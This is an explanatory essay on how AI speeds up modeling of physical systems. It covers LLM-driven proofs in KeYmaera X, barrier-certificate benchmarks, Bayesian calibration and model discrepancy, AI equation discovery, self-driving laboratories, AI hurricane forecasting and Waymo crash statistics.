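None of the three solved the other six problems, mainly because of the checker. The best attempt at each was a model that might have been correct but was too complex for the checker to evaluate within its three-minute limit. Two problems required finding an optimum, such as the launch angle at which a boat drifts least, which the logic expresses as a contest between Angel and Demon. Two had equations with terms such as square roots, including one about drones that chase one another in a shrinking triangle. The last two involved complicated motion, in one case with an acceleration that changed over time.

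The 70% figure may therefore understate how well o3 translated. But it overstates what an engineer could expect with a new machine, because the team used a known answer to pick the best of five attempts. Kabra and colleagues suggest comparing a new model's predictions with measurements, which would still require test runs.

### Five hard control problems

Kabra, Laurent and colleagues (2026) moved from writing models to proving their properties in *LLM-Powered Automatic Theorem Proving and Synthesis for Hybrid Systems and Games*. They designed five control problems that KeYmaera X's automatic methods could not solve and gave them to an agent based on GPT-5.

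The agent first describes the game in words, including which player controls what. It then writes a script of proof steps, which KeYmaera X runs. If the proof fails, the agent receives the prover's output and summarizes the findings so far and what to try next. The next attempt starts from this summary instead of the full record.

For each problem, the team ran the agent eight times, in two sets of four parallel runs. A set ended when one run found a proof or when the four runs had cost $12 in total, so the limit per problem was $24.

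| Problem | What the proof has to show | First set | Second set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reactor coolant | The system absorbs enough heat by a deadline without discharging too much coolant | 47 min, $6.90 | 40 min, $5.80 |
| Train | A train with air resistance and slow-acting air brakes can always stop in time | 44 min, $7.00 | 31 min, $5.20 |
| Predators and prey | A forest department can keep both populations above a minimum | No proof in 93 min, $12.00 | 28 min, $3.60 |
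| Chemical reaction | The temperature stays below a limit however someone switches the reaction on and off | 17 min, $2.00 | 32 min, $3.70 |
| Coupled oscillators | The sum of two positions never exceeds a bound | 27 min, $3.30 | 41 min, $5.50 |

The agent proved all five. When it received a full list of its earlier scripts and results instead of a summary, it solved only the chemical reaction and the oscillators. The list was long and contained little useful information.

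The coolant proof had taken a human expert three days, a figure Kabra and colleagues call anecdotal. If those were eight-hour days, 47 minutes is about 30 times faster. The three days cover only the proof. Someone had already written the model, including a long formula for the starting conditions under which safe control is possible.

### The predator–prey proof

The forest problem uses the Lotka–Volterra equations, a standard model of two species. If x is the number of prey and y the number of predators, then

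x' = αx − βxy,  y' = δxy − γy

Prey multiply at rate α and predators die at rate γ. The xy terms describe predators eating prey, which reduces the prey population and lets the predator population grow. The department can release animals of either species. Demon decides how long the department must wait between releases and how many times this repeats. Angel plays for the department and must keep x and y above given minimums throughout.

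The proof depends on the point at which both populations stop changing. The first equation can be written as x' = x(α − βy), so x' is zero when y = α/β. The second is y' = y(δx − γ), so y' is zero when x = γ/δ. For example, the invented values α = 0.6, β = 0.02, γ = 0.4 and δ = 0.001 give an equilibrium of 400 prey and 30 predators.

The department's strategy is to release just enough animals to reach the equilibrium. If the forest has 350 prey and 25 predators, the department releases 50 prey and five predators. Both rates of change are then zero, so the populations stay the same however long Demon makes the department wait.

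The loop invariant covers any number of waits. Its main part is

minimum prey ≤ x ≤ γ/δ  and  minimum predators ≤ y ≤ α/β

The upper limits are needed because the department can add animals but not remove them. The problem's assumptions make the invariant true at the start, and each round ends at the equilibrium, which also satisfies it. The invariant includes the minimum values that the department has to maintain. By contrast, a 2025 competition for numerical tools included a Lotka–Volterra problem that asked for results over only 3.64 units of time.

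The agent turned this argument into a 49-line script. It stated the invariant, gave γ/δ − x and α/β − y as the numbers to release, and left the remaining arithmetic to Z3. The usual rule for differential invariants did not apply directly to the equilibrium, so the agent used a less common one. It also worked around a bug in KeYmaera X that blocked one step.

The theorem is correct, but a real department could not rely on it. If someone miscounts and the forest ends up with 410 prey, the populations begin to cycle around the equilibrium. The department can't remove the extra ten animals, and the proof does not cover what happens next. The model assumes exact counts, and KeYmaera X would not warn the user that this is unrealistic.

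### Designing the controller as well

A proof that Angel can win can produce a controller nobody would want, such as one that always brakes the car. Kabra and colleagues therefore also had AI work out a control envelope, a rule that describes every choice a controller can safely make. For the car, the envelope includes the condition for holding its speed.

For this task, the team removed some assumptions from each problem and added a short description of the desired strategy, such as bringing the populations to equilibrium as soon as possible. The system works backward through the game and finds the condition that must hold before each step. It calculates simple conditions directly. For loops and continuous motion, the language model proposes a condition, and Z3 or KeYmaera X checks it. If the check fails, the language model chooses whether to look for a harder proof or go back and change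 an earlier proposal.

With four runs and $10 per problem, the system solved four of the five problems. It probably failed on the coolant problem, which used its entire budget. An earlier tool for the same task solved none. In the forest problem, the system found the number of animals to release and the requirement that neither population starts above its equilibrium.

When the team removed the initial planning step, three problems still ended with a verified rule, but one of those rules was not the strategy the user had described. The checker accepted that rule because it was safe.

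### BarrierBench and its successors

More teams have tested AI on certificates than on full proofs in KeYmaera X. BarrierBench consists of 100 systems with one to eight changing quantities. For 68 of them, the AI must also design a controller. Taheri and colleagues divided the work among three agents. The first looks for a similar problem solved earlier, and the second proposes a certificate. The third tests the proposal at 5,000 sample points and then passes it to SMT solvers, programs that search for a counterexample and can prove that none exists.

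With a single prompt, Claude Sonnet 4 solved 41 of the 100 problems and ChatGPT-4o solved 17. With all three agents, the scores rose to 90 and 46. Claude solved 49 problems on its first attempt, helped by the examples the first agent retrieved. The ten problems it never solved were highly nonlinear, and some mixed trigonometric and exponential terms. In some cases the AI found no valid certificate, and in others the solvers ran out of time.

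The score of 90 looks less impressive after a later audit. *LLM2Cert* (Cao, Song and colleagues, 2026) reviewed the benchmark and kept only 32 of its 100 systems as distinct problems. It dropped the rest mostly because a controller could cancel the difficult terms, because additional quantities had little effect on the others, or because the systems were variants of one another. It kept none of the nine systems with five or more quantities. Near-duplicates make a benchmark easier for an agent that looks up its earlier solutions.

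Three studies from 2026 took different approaches. Ren and Zhao trained a language model with only 0.6 billion parameters to write barrier certificates. To produce its training data, they chose each certificate first and then constructed a system that it fits. To find Lyapunov functions, Fu and colleagues use a language model to propose the terms, such as x₁² or x₁x₂, and an optimizer to calculate the coefficients. Cao and colleagues send each condition either to SMT solvers or to an agent that writes proofs in Lean.

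| Study | Test problems | Solved | Comparison on the same problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ren and Zhao | 1,000 generated systems | 61% | 59% for a neural-network tool, 36% for a conventional solver |
| Fu and colleagues | 109 systems from the control literature | 92 | 68 for the best conventional tool |
| Fu and colleagues | 600 generated systems | 326 | 174 for the best conventional tool |
| Cao and colleagues | 105 systems, including the 32 from BarrierBench | 81 | 63 for a single proposal without feedback |

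The studies differ in what they count as solved. Fu and colleagues include certificates that passed numerical tests without a full proof. Cao and colleagues require an exact proof of every condition, and they rechecked the results of older tools by this standard. On the 51 systems that at least one of those tools could handle, the tools together solved 19 by their own standards, but only 11 of the 19 certificates met the exact conditions. Some tools leave out a small region around the resting point or tolerate small numerical violations. The new tool solved 40 of the 51 systems under the exact conditions.

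Checking certificates can be difficult. In the same study, SMT solvers proved all 41 certificates for polynomial systems, in under two seconds on average, but only 18 of the 40 others, even with 15 minutes per condition. Adding Lean proofs settled the remaining 22. One of these had a condition containing a cosine, and the solver stopped after 30 seconds without proving it. The AI's third attempt at a Lean proof succeeded by combining simple facts, such as that 1 + cos x is never negative.

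As in the work with KeYmaera X, the agent did better with well-organized feedback. It repaired one of 26 failed Lean proofs when told only that they had failed, 17 when given the raw error messages, and 21 when the messages classified the error and suggested existing theorems.

### From small problems to industrial systems

All these systems are small. Cao and colleagues argue that researchers have long chosen test problems to suit their solvers rather than engineers' needs. Of the 233 problems they collected, 29 had five or more changing quantities, and only seven of those were distinct and truly complex, so they built 14 new systems with five to ten quantities. Their method solved eight of these, compared with 66 of the 80 from the literature. Ren and Zhao's success rate likewise fell from 82% for systems with two quantities to 50% for those with five. A power grid can have thousands of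 changing quantities and is also subject to random disturbances, which Cao and colleagues leave for future work.

AI is improving at math too quickly for these scores to remain a good guide. Kabra and colleagues used GPT-5 for their proofs, and Taheri and colleagues used even older models. The Navier–Stokes proof AI has since found is far harder than anything in these benchmarks. Cao and colleagues, using a newer model and Lean, solved eight of BarrierBench's ten leftover problems within a year. Of their own 24 failures, 19 were runs that hit a time limit, and no run had more than 40 minutes. Longer runs and better models will probably solve many of the rest.

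Stronger AI may also work around slow solvers, as AI already did with the cosine. A good mathematician splits a large inequality into steps that are each easy to check, while an automatic solver treats it as a single problem. If AI can split inequalities in fifty variables this way, as it now does with two, the limits of today's solvers will matter much less.

Industrial proofs also don't need a model of the entire machine. The proofs about the aircraft system ACAS X use a simplified model of how two aircraft move, and the train in Kabra and colleagues' study has only a handful of changing quantities. Success on a small problem is directly relevant to industry here. But somebody has to show that the small model allows for everything the real machine can do, and none of these benchmarks tests that. The equations in the benchmarks are correct by definition, and no one compared them with a real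 train or reactor.

The results are strong evidence that AI can speed up proofs, and weaker evidence that it can speed up writing models. AI has already replaced days of expert proof work on problems of realistic difficulty, but the best evidence that it can translate models into formal logic comes from 20 textbook problems with known answers.

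## Choosing assumptions and parameter values

In textbook problems, somebody has already decided what the model should contain. A modeler with a real system has to decide what to leave out, which equations to use for the rest, and what numbers to put into them. Take a ball that falls from a height h. If the modeler leaves out the air, the ball lands after

t = √(2h/g)

seconds, where g is the acceleration due to gravity, about 9.81 m/s².

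A modeler can often decide by reasoning alone which effects to leave out. Air drag on a sphere is roughly ½ρCAv², where ρ is the density of air, C a shape factor of about 0.5, A the sphere's cross-section and v its speed. For a hollow plastic ball 7 cm wide and weighing 20 g, the drag at the end of a 2 m fall is almost a quarter of the ball's weight, so the model needs air resistance. For a solid steel ball of the same size, it is about 0.3%, and most modelers would ignore it. An AI can make such estimates for dozens of possible effects in a few minutes, but only for effects it identifies.

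Reasoning also narrows the choice of equation, because many candidates have the wrong units or contradict known physics. It helps least with parameter values. For example, the shape factor of 0.5 comes from experiments on smooth spheres, and somebody would normally have to measure a new one for a ball with holes.

### Assumptions that formalization exposes

Translating an argument into formal logic reveals assumptions that its author never wrote down. In the mean-velocity problem used by Kabra and colleagues, for example, the textbook formula requires positive values of v₀ and v₁ + v₂ as well as a non-zero distance. If v₀, v₁ and v₂ are 60, 20 and −30 km/h, the point moves backward overall in the second part of its journey and never arrives, yet the formula gives a mean velocity of −10.9 km/h.

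Professional work has similar gaps. *PaperFormalizer* (2026), which describes a system that helps researchers translate their papers into Lean, lists boundary cases, missing conditions and unstated assumptions as details that authors overlook even after several rounds of proofreading. In physics, *Formalizing the stability of the two Higgs doublet model potential into Lean* (2026) reports an error that invalidates a published theorem about an extension of the standard theory of particle physics. Its author believes this is the first non-trivial error found in a physics research paper through formalization. The error affects only cases on the border between stable and unstable, so it probably does little harm to later work.

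AI now makes this kind of check much easier. For *An equidistribution conjecture for quotient-closed and submodule-closed subcategories* (2026), a pure mathematics paper, GPT-5.6-Sol worked for eight days on translating almost the entire text into Lean, which rejects any proof with a missing step. By the second day, the model had found gaps in two arguments that several independent AI reviews had missed, and it repaired them.

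However, Lean will accept a theorem that assumes too much. A day or two after that first translation, a comparison with the manuscript showed that parts of the main theorem still depended on extra hypotheses that the paper had not justified. *AxQM* (2026), a benchmark of proofs in quantum mechanics, describes the same fault in formalized physics. One theorem was supposed to show what a quantum circuit does, but it took the circuit's action as a hypothesis and so skipped the algorithm.

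*AxQM* also identifies a limit that better AI will not remove. Physics texts use the same words for a physical object and the mathematical object that represents it, and a proof assistant cannot check the step from one to the other, even in principle. For example, one can prove in Lean that a ball dropped from height h without air resistance lands after √(2h/g) seconds. Lean will accept the proof even if air resistance matters for the real ball, because leaving it out is not a mathematical error.

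### Wrong numbers or a wrong model

Measurements can reveal a missing effect, but they may also hide it in one of the parameters. The standard way to describe the problem comes from Kennedy and O'Hagan (2001), in *Bayesian Calibration of Computer Models*:

observation = model(x, θ) + discrepancy(x) + noise

Here x stands for the conditions of the experiment, such as the height of the fall, and θ for the unknown parameters, such as g. The noise is the random error in each measurement. Model discrepancy is the difference between reality and the model's prediction that remains even with the best parameter values, because every model simplifies.

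A textbook chapter, *Calibration and Sensitivity*, applies this equation to 63 timed drops of a wiffle ball, a light plastic ball full of holes. The model ignores air, and the chapter treats g as unknown. The best fit gives g = 7.39 m/s², a quarter below the true value. The fit included a discrepancy term that could have accounted for the air, but the method also allows a low value of g to account for part of the air's effect. This may not matter to someone who only wants to predict the fall of wiffle balls from similar heights. But for a steel ball that falls 2 m, the model with the fitted value predicts 0.74 seconds, and the real ball takes 0.64.

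Brynjarsdottir and O'Hagan (2014) show that this difficulty is general. For any value of θ, even an absurd one, the equation fits perfectly if the discrepancy equals reality minus the model's prediction for that θ. With unlimited data, a modeler would learn exactly how the real system behaves within the tested range, but not how to divide that behavior between the parameters and the discrepancy. Statisticians call such parameters non-identifiable.

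### A machine with friction

O'Hagan (2015), in *Inverting an Imperfect Model*, illustrates the consequences with an imaginary machine that turns effort x into work. The model is a straight line, work = βx, and β has a physical meaning as the machine's efficiency at very low effort. Its true value is 0.65. Friction takes a growing share as the effort increases, so the real machine delivers

0.65x / (1 + 0.05x)

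If engineers test the machine at efforts between 0.1 and 4 and fit the line without a discrepancy term, their estimate of β approaches 0.565 as they collect more data. It would approach 0.605 with tests between 0.1 and 2, and 0.529 with tests between 2 and 6. More data therefore makes the engineers more confident in a wrong value. In O'Hagan's example with 91 measurements between 0.1 and 4, the estimate is 0.571 with a standard deviation of 0.012, so the true value is more than six standard deviations away.

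The table compares the real machine with two lines, one using the fitted value and one the true value of β.

| Effort | Actual work | Line with β = 0.565 (fitted) | Line with β = 0.65 (true) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.18 | 1.13 | 1.30 |
| 4 | 2.17 | 2.26 | 2.60 |
| 6 | 3.00 | 3.39 | 3.90 |
| 20 | 6.50 | 11.30 | 13.00 |

At efforts of 2 and 4, inside the tested range, the fitted line is off by less than 5%. At 20, it predicts 74% too much work, and the line with the true efficiency predicts 100% too much. So learning the correct parameter does not make extrapolation safe unless the engineers also know how the discrepancy grows.

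Adding a flexible discrepancy curve solves part of the problem. Predictions within the tested range become accurate and improve with more data. The uncertainty range for β becomes much wider and more realistic, but in O'Hagan's example it still misses the true value. Outside the tested range, there are no data to constrain the curve.

Brynjarsdottir and O'Hagan recovered the true efficiency only when they gave the analysis realistic information about the discrepancy. Friction losses are zero at zero effort and grow as effort increases, so their analysis required the discrepancy to start at zero and become more negative. An engineer, or an AI that knows about friction, can supply this information without running a test. Reasoning can therefore improve parameter values by limiting the form of the discrepancy. For extrapolation, the information must also be correct for untested conditions, which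 O'Hagan calls "seriously challenging".

The most recent methods still depend on such information. In *Bayesian Calibration of Computer Experiments and Extrapolation*, Li and Xiong (2026) make the parameters identifiable by fixing in advance the average discrepancy over selected parts of the tested range. The modeler sets this average to zero unless they know a better value. When Li and Xiong applied their method to mirrors for the extreme ultraviolet light used in chip production, it accurately predicted how the mirrors respond to temperatures far above those in the fitted data, while earlier methods did much worse.

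The result depends on where the modeler expects the model to be right. For the machine with friction, if we assume that the discrepancy averages zero over all efforts from 0 to 4, β is about 0.57, hardly better than the ordinary fit. If we assume this only for efforts below 0.5, where friction hardly matters, β is 0.64. Both estimates use the same measurements, so we need knowledge of the machine to choose between the assumptions.

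### Equations that AI proposes

AI can also propose the equation itself. *From Data to Theory* (Alfred and Sundararaghavan, 2026) describes an agent that recalls or invents an equation for a material, writes the code and fits the equation to data. Agents based on GPT-4 and GPT-5 both found the textbook relation between a metal's grain size and its strength, and fitted it to measurements of a magnesium alloy. Predictions for new datasets were reliable for this relation and for a well-known law of crack growth. For less familiar relations, the agent sometimes returned wrong or incomplete equations that fitted the data well, so a modeler can't rely on a poor fit to reveal a missing term.

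Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026) ran a broader test in *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?*. They collected 118 problems from current research in six disciplines and gave them to 14 language models. One part of the test uses existing scientific data, with some of it held back. Depending on the problem, the held-back data lies outside the fitted range, comes from a later period, or concerns different objects. For example, a model given data on 11 crystals must predict how three others bend light.

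GPT-6 averaged 51 on new data, on a scale where the best published formula scores 50 and a perfect prediction scores 100. It did best where it could rely least on memory. Huang and colleagues identified 46 problems whose published formula none of the 14 models could reproduce from a list of the variables, and GPT-6 beat the published formula on 59% of them. These results suggest that AI can already improve the choice of equation in many fields. But the average combines extrapolation with easier kinds of prediction, so it doesn't show how well the equations predict outside the fitted range.

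Better fit was also a poor predictor of scientific validity. An AI judge checked each formula against physical requirements from the literature, and its verdicts agreed with those of human experts about as well as the experts agreed with one another. When two models' formulas for the same problem differed in fit, the better-fitting formula was more valid in only 53.6% of cases, counting ties as half, compared with 50% expected by chance. One model's best-fitting formula for a nuclear physics problem contained a resonance peak that does not exist.

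In the other part of the test, the researchers invented a variant of each published law, built a simulator from it, and let the language models choose which experiments to run on it. GPT-6 recovered the complete hidden law in 42% of the problems, and the much older GPT-4o-mini never did. GPT-6 also scored far better than its predecessor, GPT-5.5, so this ability is improving quickly.

Smaller studies have tested extrapolation directly. In *Foundation models for equation discovery in high energy physics* (2025), a language model and the conventional search program PySR each fitted a formula for the directions in which particles leave a collision, using data from only the central part of the range. The language model's formula stayed closer to the true distribution outside that part, probably because the model could use information about what kind of quantity it was fitting. Xia, Sun and Liu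 report in *SR-Scientist* (2025) that equations found by their agent also generalize to data outside the fitted domain. In *Evaluating Large Language Models in Scientific Discovery* (2025), DeepSeek-R1 was the most accurate model inside the fitted range but generalized less well beyond it than GPT-5.

So knowledge of physics does help AI extrapolate, but the particle data came from a simulation in which one formula applied everywhere. In a real machine, an effect that is negligible in the tested range may dominate outside it, as friction does at an effort of 20.

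### Agents that calibrate simulations

After choosing the equations, a modeler has to find parameter values that make the simulation match the measurements. Han, Uzuoka and Ueda (2026) gave this task to AI agents in *Connecting AI Agents to Live Discrete Element Simulations via the Model Context Protocol*. Their simulation represents sand as 5,000 spheres that press and roll against one another. Real grains are not spheres, so modelers cannot look up the friction between the simulated ones. Instead, they adjust it until the simulated sand behaves like real sand.

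The real data came from a laboratory test in which researchers compressed dense sand from above while keeping the pressure from the sides constant. The agents could adjust four parameters: the stiffness of the contacts, the sliding friction, the rolling friction and how densely the spheres were packed. They had to match the sand's measured stiffness, peak strength and rate of expansion at peak strength, each within a tolerance, such as 10% for strength.

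The agents worked on live simulations, so they could read the state of the sand during a run and stop it if something looked wrong. In the first session, the simulated sand was five times too strong. The agent checked the recorded pressures and found that the side walls could not move outward fast enough. Lowering the friction to correct the strength would have hidden this set-up fault in a parameter. The agent discarded the run, allowed the walls to move faster, and met all three targets four runs later.

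Han and colleagues then gave the same task to seven language models, three times each and without human help. Twenty of the 21 sessions succeeded, and sessions cost between $0.10 and $6.23 each. In eight sessions, agents stopped a simulation early because of what they read in its output. The study did not compare the agents with human modelers, but at these prices the search for parameter values need not delay a project for long.

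The results also show that a successful calibration is weak evidence that the parameter values are right. Most sessions ended with a sliding friction between 0.42 and 0.57, but one met all three targets with 0.90. With four adjustable parameters and three loose targets, several sets of values can fit. The models were less accurate on quantities that the agents did not have to match. The real sand reached its greatest strength at 6.3% compression, while two calibrated models, built in different simulation programs, reached theirs at 5.5% and 3.5%. All the data came from a single laboratory test at one side pressure, so the study cannot show whether the parameters would be right for sand deeper underground, where the pressure is higher.

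Other calibration agents also combine background knowledge with trial runs. In *Agentic Calibration of Grey-Box Simulation Models* (2026), the language model receives a description of a disease simulation and the clinical meaning of each parameter, information that a conventional optimizer cannot use. *Real-to-Sim Calibration of Bosch Etching Simulators with Few-Shot XSEM Data* (2026) uses a language model to suggest parameter values for a chip-etching simulation in the early rounds, when there are too few results to train a conventional method. The agent in *Agentic Systems for Calibrating Cosmological Simulations* (2026) first tries its ideas on an approximation that takes less computation than the full simulation, so that it needs fewer full runs.

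The cosmology agent stops when its error falls below a threshold or its computing budget runs out. This rule is sensible for finding a good fit, but a wrong value that compensates for a missing effect can meet the threshold as easily as the right value. For example, the fitted g of 7.39 m/s² could pass such a test if all the data came from wiffle balls. A faster or more thorough search doesn't fix this problem.

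### Overlooked effects and shared blind spots

The best argument that AI will improve assumptions is that modelers often overlook effects that are already well understood. A modeler who forgets air resistance, for example, needs only a reminder. An AI trained on the literature of many fields can remind a mechanical engineer of an effect that chemists know well. It can also estimate how large each effect would be and write a version of the model that includes it. Such a search used to take more time than most projects had. GPT-6 succeeded on problems whose published formulas it could not recall, which suggests that AI can contribute more than reminders.

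But several AI models may all miss the same thing. One of Huang and colleagues' invented laws was a variant of the Beer–Lambert law, which describes how a substance absorbs light. All 14 language models found the published form, but none found the complete variant. They may have stopped at the published form because it was familiar, although the added part may also have been hard to detect. Several AI reviews had also missed the gaps in the mathematics paper.

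The agreement among the sand calibrations is weak evidence for a similar reason. Nineteen of the 21 parameter sets fell within a small region, which shows that the procedure is repeatable. But every agent used the same spheres, contact law and laboratory test. If spheres are a poor substitute for real grains under higher pressure, all 21 parameter sets share that fault.

An AI may produce the right equation but fail to choose it. Huang and colleagues had a small model, GPT-5.4-mini, pick the best of five of its own proposals. In 60% of cases, another of the five was at least as good in both fit and scientific validity and better in at least one. Stronger models seem to choose better. Within a single attempt, the formula GPT-6 submitted fitted almost as well as the best one it had tried.

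People have blind spots too, and GPT-6 improved on formulas that specialists had published. So the danger is greatest where a team relies on agreement between AI models instead of a different kind of check. Lean exposed the gaps in the mathematics paper because it works differently from a reviewer. For a physical model, the corresponding check is an experiment for which rival models predict different results, and AI can help to find one. A straight line and a curve with friction look much alike at efforts between 0.1 and 4, but at an effort of 20 they predict 11.3 and 6.5 units of work. One measurement at 20 would help the engineers more in choosing between the models than another hundred between 0.1 and 4.

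## Collecting data and running physical experiments

AI can work out in minutes which measurement would best distinguish two rival models, but someone still has to make the measurement. For example, getting a trustworthy value of b for the braking car model requires a series of stops on a wet road. Such a test has six parts, and AI shortens some much more than others.

| Part | For the braking car | What AI can shorten |
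|---|---|---|
| Design | Choosing speeds, tires, surfaces and the number of stops | Nearly all of it |
| Preparation | Fitting sensors and wetting the track evenly | Instructions and paperwork, and physical handling where robots can do it |
| Access to equipment | Waiting for a free slot on the track | Little, except by asking for fewer tests |
| The physical process | Braking for about 7 seconds, then letting the brakes cool | Nothing, unless a faster process gives the same information |
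| Measurement | Recording speed and deceleration | Reading images and other complicated signals |
| Analysis | Estimating b and its uncertainty | Nearly all of it |

AI can therefore reduce the total by choosing experiments so well that fewer are needed and by controlling machines that run more of them per day.

### Automated laboratories

A self-driving laboratory does both. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (King, 2026) describes its cycle, in which software predicts the results of possible experiments and picks one, robots carry it out and measure the result, and the software learns from that result before picking again. Most such laboratories use Bayesian optimization, which fits a statistical model to the results so far. The model gives a prediction and an uncertainty for every untried experiment, and the software picks one that is expected to give a good result, a lot of information,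 or both.

Adesiji, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Self-Driving Labs*, reviewed 42 studies that compare such methods with a reference strategy. Their main measure is the acceleration factor:

experiments the reference strategy needs / experiments the algorithm needs

Both counts are for reaching the same level of performance. The median factor was 6, and the range ran from 1.3 to 100.

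The most common baseline was random choice, which is a weak one. If 1% of all possible designs are good enough, the chance that n random picks all miss them is 0.99ⁿ, which falls to one half after 69 picks. An algorithm that reduces the number of picks by a factor of 6 would need about 12 to reach the same odds.

Comparisons with people show smaller gains, at least at first. In a simulated search for the best temperature to make a material, human experts needed 13 or 14 trials and the algorithm needed ten, a factor of about 1.3. Another comparison used recorded results from a chemical reaction with ten adjustable quantities. Over the first five experiments, 50 expert chemists got yields 15% higher than the algorithm's, but the algorithm had overtaken them by the 15th. Within 50 experiments it found the best conditions, which none of the chemists did. Adesiji and colleagues found that the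 factor tends to rise with the number of adjustable quantities.

The efficiency gain also depends on the target. One automated laboratory built and tested small structures to find the toughest design. Its algorithm was 18 times as efficient as a grid of 600 designs at reaching the grid's best result, and 56 times as efficient at reaching the algorithm's own best result. Yet after equal numbers of experiments, the algorithm's best structure was at most about 1.2 times as tough as the grid's. More important for modelers, the same laboratory found that the algorithm needed only a tenth as many experiments when it started with results from finite element simulations.

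All these figures describe searches for the best design. A search algorithm soon stops testing regions that look poor, but validation has to cover all the conditions in which people will use the model. So a sixfold gain in optimization doesn't mean that engineers could validate a model with a sixth of the tests. The gains should apply better to calibration and to choosing between rival models, where a few well-chosen measurements can be enough.

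### The biomedical estimate

In *What are the limits to biomedical research acceleration through general-purpose AI?*, Hebenstreit, Convalexius and colleagues (2025) collected 20 reported speedups from 16 publications. They concluded that advanced AI might make physical tasks 25 times faster and cognitive tasks, such as reading, planning and analysis, 100 times faster.

The reported speedups fell into two groups, one below 3, and the other above 10 for physical tasks and above 50 for cognitive ones. Hebenstreit and colleagues chose a factor of 2 to represent AI at the time. Instead of averaging the upper group, they picked values from it that they considered cautious, 25 for physical tasks and 100 for cognitive ones.

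The baselines in the upper group vary a lot. One robot ran 688 chemical experiments in eight days. A person who needed half a day for each would have taken 344 days, so the speedup is about 40. But the robot gained most of this by handling 16 samples in parallel and working without breaks, neither of which makes any single reaction faster. In a less favorable case, a robotic system made 20 compounds in 72 hours instead of 120, a speedup of 1.7. Among the cognitive results, software wrote encyclopedia-style articles in eight minutes, 75 to 300 times faster than the 10 to 40 hours that human editors report.

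Hebenstreit and colleagues calculate a project's total time using the same logic as Amdahl's law. AI shortens most of the work, but not the time spent waiting for biological processes. Their example is a three-year project with three months of unavoidable waiting, such as for cells to grow.

| Part of the project | Original | 2 times faster | 100 times (cognitive) and 25 times (physical) faster |
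|---|---|---|---|
| Cognitive work | 24 months | 12 months | 0.2 months |
| Compressible laboratory work | 9 months | 4.5 months | 0.4 months |
| Biological waiting | 3 months | 3 months | 3 months |
| Total | 36 months | 19.5 months | 3.6 months |

Under the most favorable assumptions, the project becomes ten times faster, and waiting grows from 8% to 83% of the total time. The laboratory stage as a whole shrinks from 12 months to about 3.4, making it only about 3.6 times faster. If nine of the 12 laboratory months were waiting time, the whole project would still take more than nine months.

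The team also asked eight senior biomedical researchers about projects they had led. Seven of them said a factor of 25 was too high for running experiments, and all seven who answered the question said 100 was too high for designing them. One pointed out that taking blood from 200 people takes a certain amount of time, and another had to measure an effect three months after a treatment. AI has become much better at cognitive work since the team finished its literature search in March 2025, so the doubts about experimental design may be out of date, but the three-month wait has not become shorter.

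### Crash, flight and ageing tests

Few of the benchmarks for automated laboratories resemble the tests that engineers use to validate a vehicle or an aircraft. The closest ones in Adesiji and colleagues' review concern the toughness of small structures, the strength of concrete and the number of charging cycles a battery survives. In replays of recorded battery tests, algorithms found long-lived designs with between a fifth and a half as many experiments as random search, but they did not shorten the individual tests. Whether such gains would carry over to larger tests depends on where they came from.

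In a car crash test, the crash lasts a fraction of a second, and the crew spends its time preparing the car and dummies beforehand and studying the recordings afterward. AI can shorten the analysis and help choose the most informative crash, but every test destroys a car, so a laboratory can't run 16 tests around the clock as the robot chemist does. Tests of small parts are more like the automated search for tough structures, because a machine can make and break many cheap samples.

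In flight testing, too, AI helps mainly by helping engineers choose better tests and analyze the results faster. If AI interprets the data from one flight within minutes, engineers can use the results to plan the next one the same day. Each flight still happens in real time and needs an aircraft, a crew and suitable weather. To fly tests in parallel, the manufacturer has to build more prototypes.

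In ageing tests, the physical process takes most of the time. A chamber can hold hundreds of samples at once, but ten years of exposure still take ten years. Engineers shorten the tests by heating the samples. By a common rule of thumb, chemical reactions run twice as fast for every 10 °C increase, so a material at 60 °C ages 16 times as fast as at 20 °C, and ten years of ageing take seven and a half months. This is correct only if heat speeds up the same reactions that occur in normal use and doesn't start new ones. An AI that knows the chemistry may well predict where the rule fails, but confirming the prediction still requires slower tests at lower temperatures.

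### Hurricane forecasts

In weather forecasting, most of the measuring is already done. AI weather models are neural networks that learn from records of past weather, including thousands of storms, instead of solving the equations of the atmosphere as conventional models do. Developers can test a new version immediately on past storms left out of the training data. They can then check each new forecast within days by seeing whether the predicted storm arrives.

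Progress has been fast. The US National Hurricane Center began using AI models in June 2025. In August 2026, Google DeepMind's *AI model achieves breakthrough in forecasting cyclones* (2026) announced that Google's model can give an extra day of warning. The model's three-day forecasts are on average as good as earlier models' two-day forecasts, according to The Straits Times' *AI sharpens hurricane forecasts, but humans still call the shots*. Lowry (2026), in *The AI Model that Continues to Blow Away the Competition*, reported in September that the model had so far predicted that season's storm tracks better than all other public models. It also beat the center's official track forecasts in both the Atlantic and the Pacific.

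In October 2026, conventional models at first predicted that Hurricane Isaias would head toward southeastern Louisiana, while Google DeepMind's model predicted the western Florida Panhandle, where the storm came ashore as a Category 2 hurricane. In KJZZ's *How AI is transforming hurricane forecasts* (2026), the hurricane researcher Brian McNoldy notes that new models usually take years to refine, but DeepMind's was among the best almost immediately.

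Neither forecasters nor the model's developers can fully explain its predictions, so forecasters trust it because of its record. KSL's *Why the National Hurricane Center bet big on AI to forecast Isaias* recounts that in 2025 they relied on it to forecast that Hurricane Melissa would reach Category 5 while its winds were still only 80 mph. They could also run the model alongside older ones before depending on it, so its early mistakes didn't have to harm anyone.

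The weather archive contains decades of readings from satellites, aircraft and ground stations, and Dan Brown of the hurricane center told The Straits Times that the AI models were trained on a baseline built with physics-based models. A team modeling a new machine has none of these advantages. The weather case is good evidence that AI can turn existing data into better predictions very quickly, but much weaker evidence about how quickly people can collect new data.

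### Driverless cars

Much of the evidence on the safety of driverless cars had to come from driving them. Waymo, the largest American operator, reports that its cars had covered 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. They were in 0.67 crashes with injuries per million miles, 82% fewer than the 3.77 for human drivers on similar streets in the same areas. They were in about 3 crashes with serious or fatal injuries, 95% fewer than the roughly 58 expected of human drivers.

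Waymo has to report even minor contact, while people leave many crashes unreported, so Waymo's analysts raise the human injury figures to account for the estimated 32% not reported to police. When comparing crash rates, they also give more weight to the areas where Waymo's cars drive most. Outside researchers at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety used another method and reached a similar result. They studied about 50 million of Waymo's miles and found an injury-crash rate 81% below that of human drivers, according to ConsumerAffairs' *Waymo driverless cars crash less often than human drivers, IIHS study finds*.

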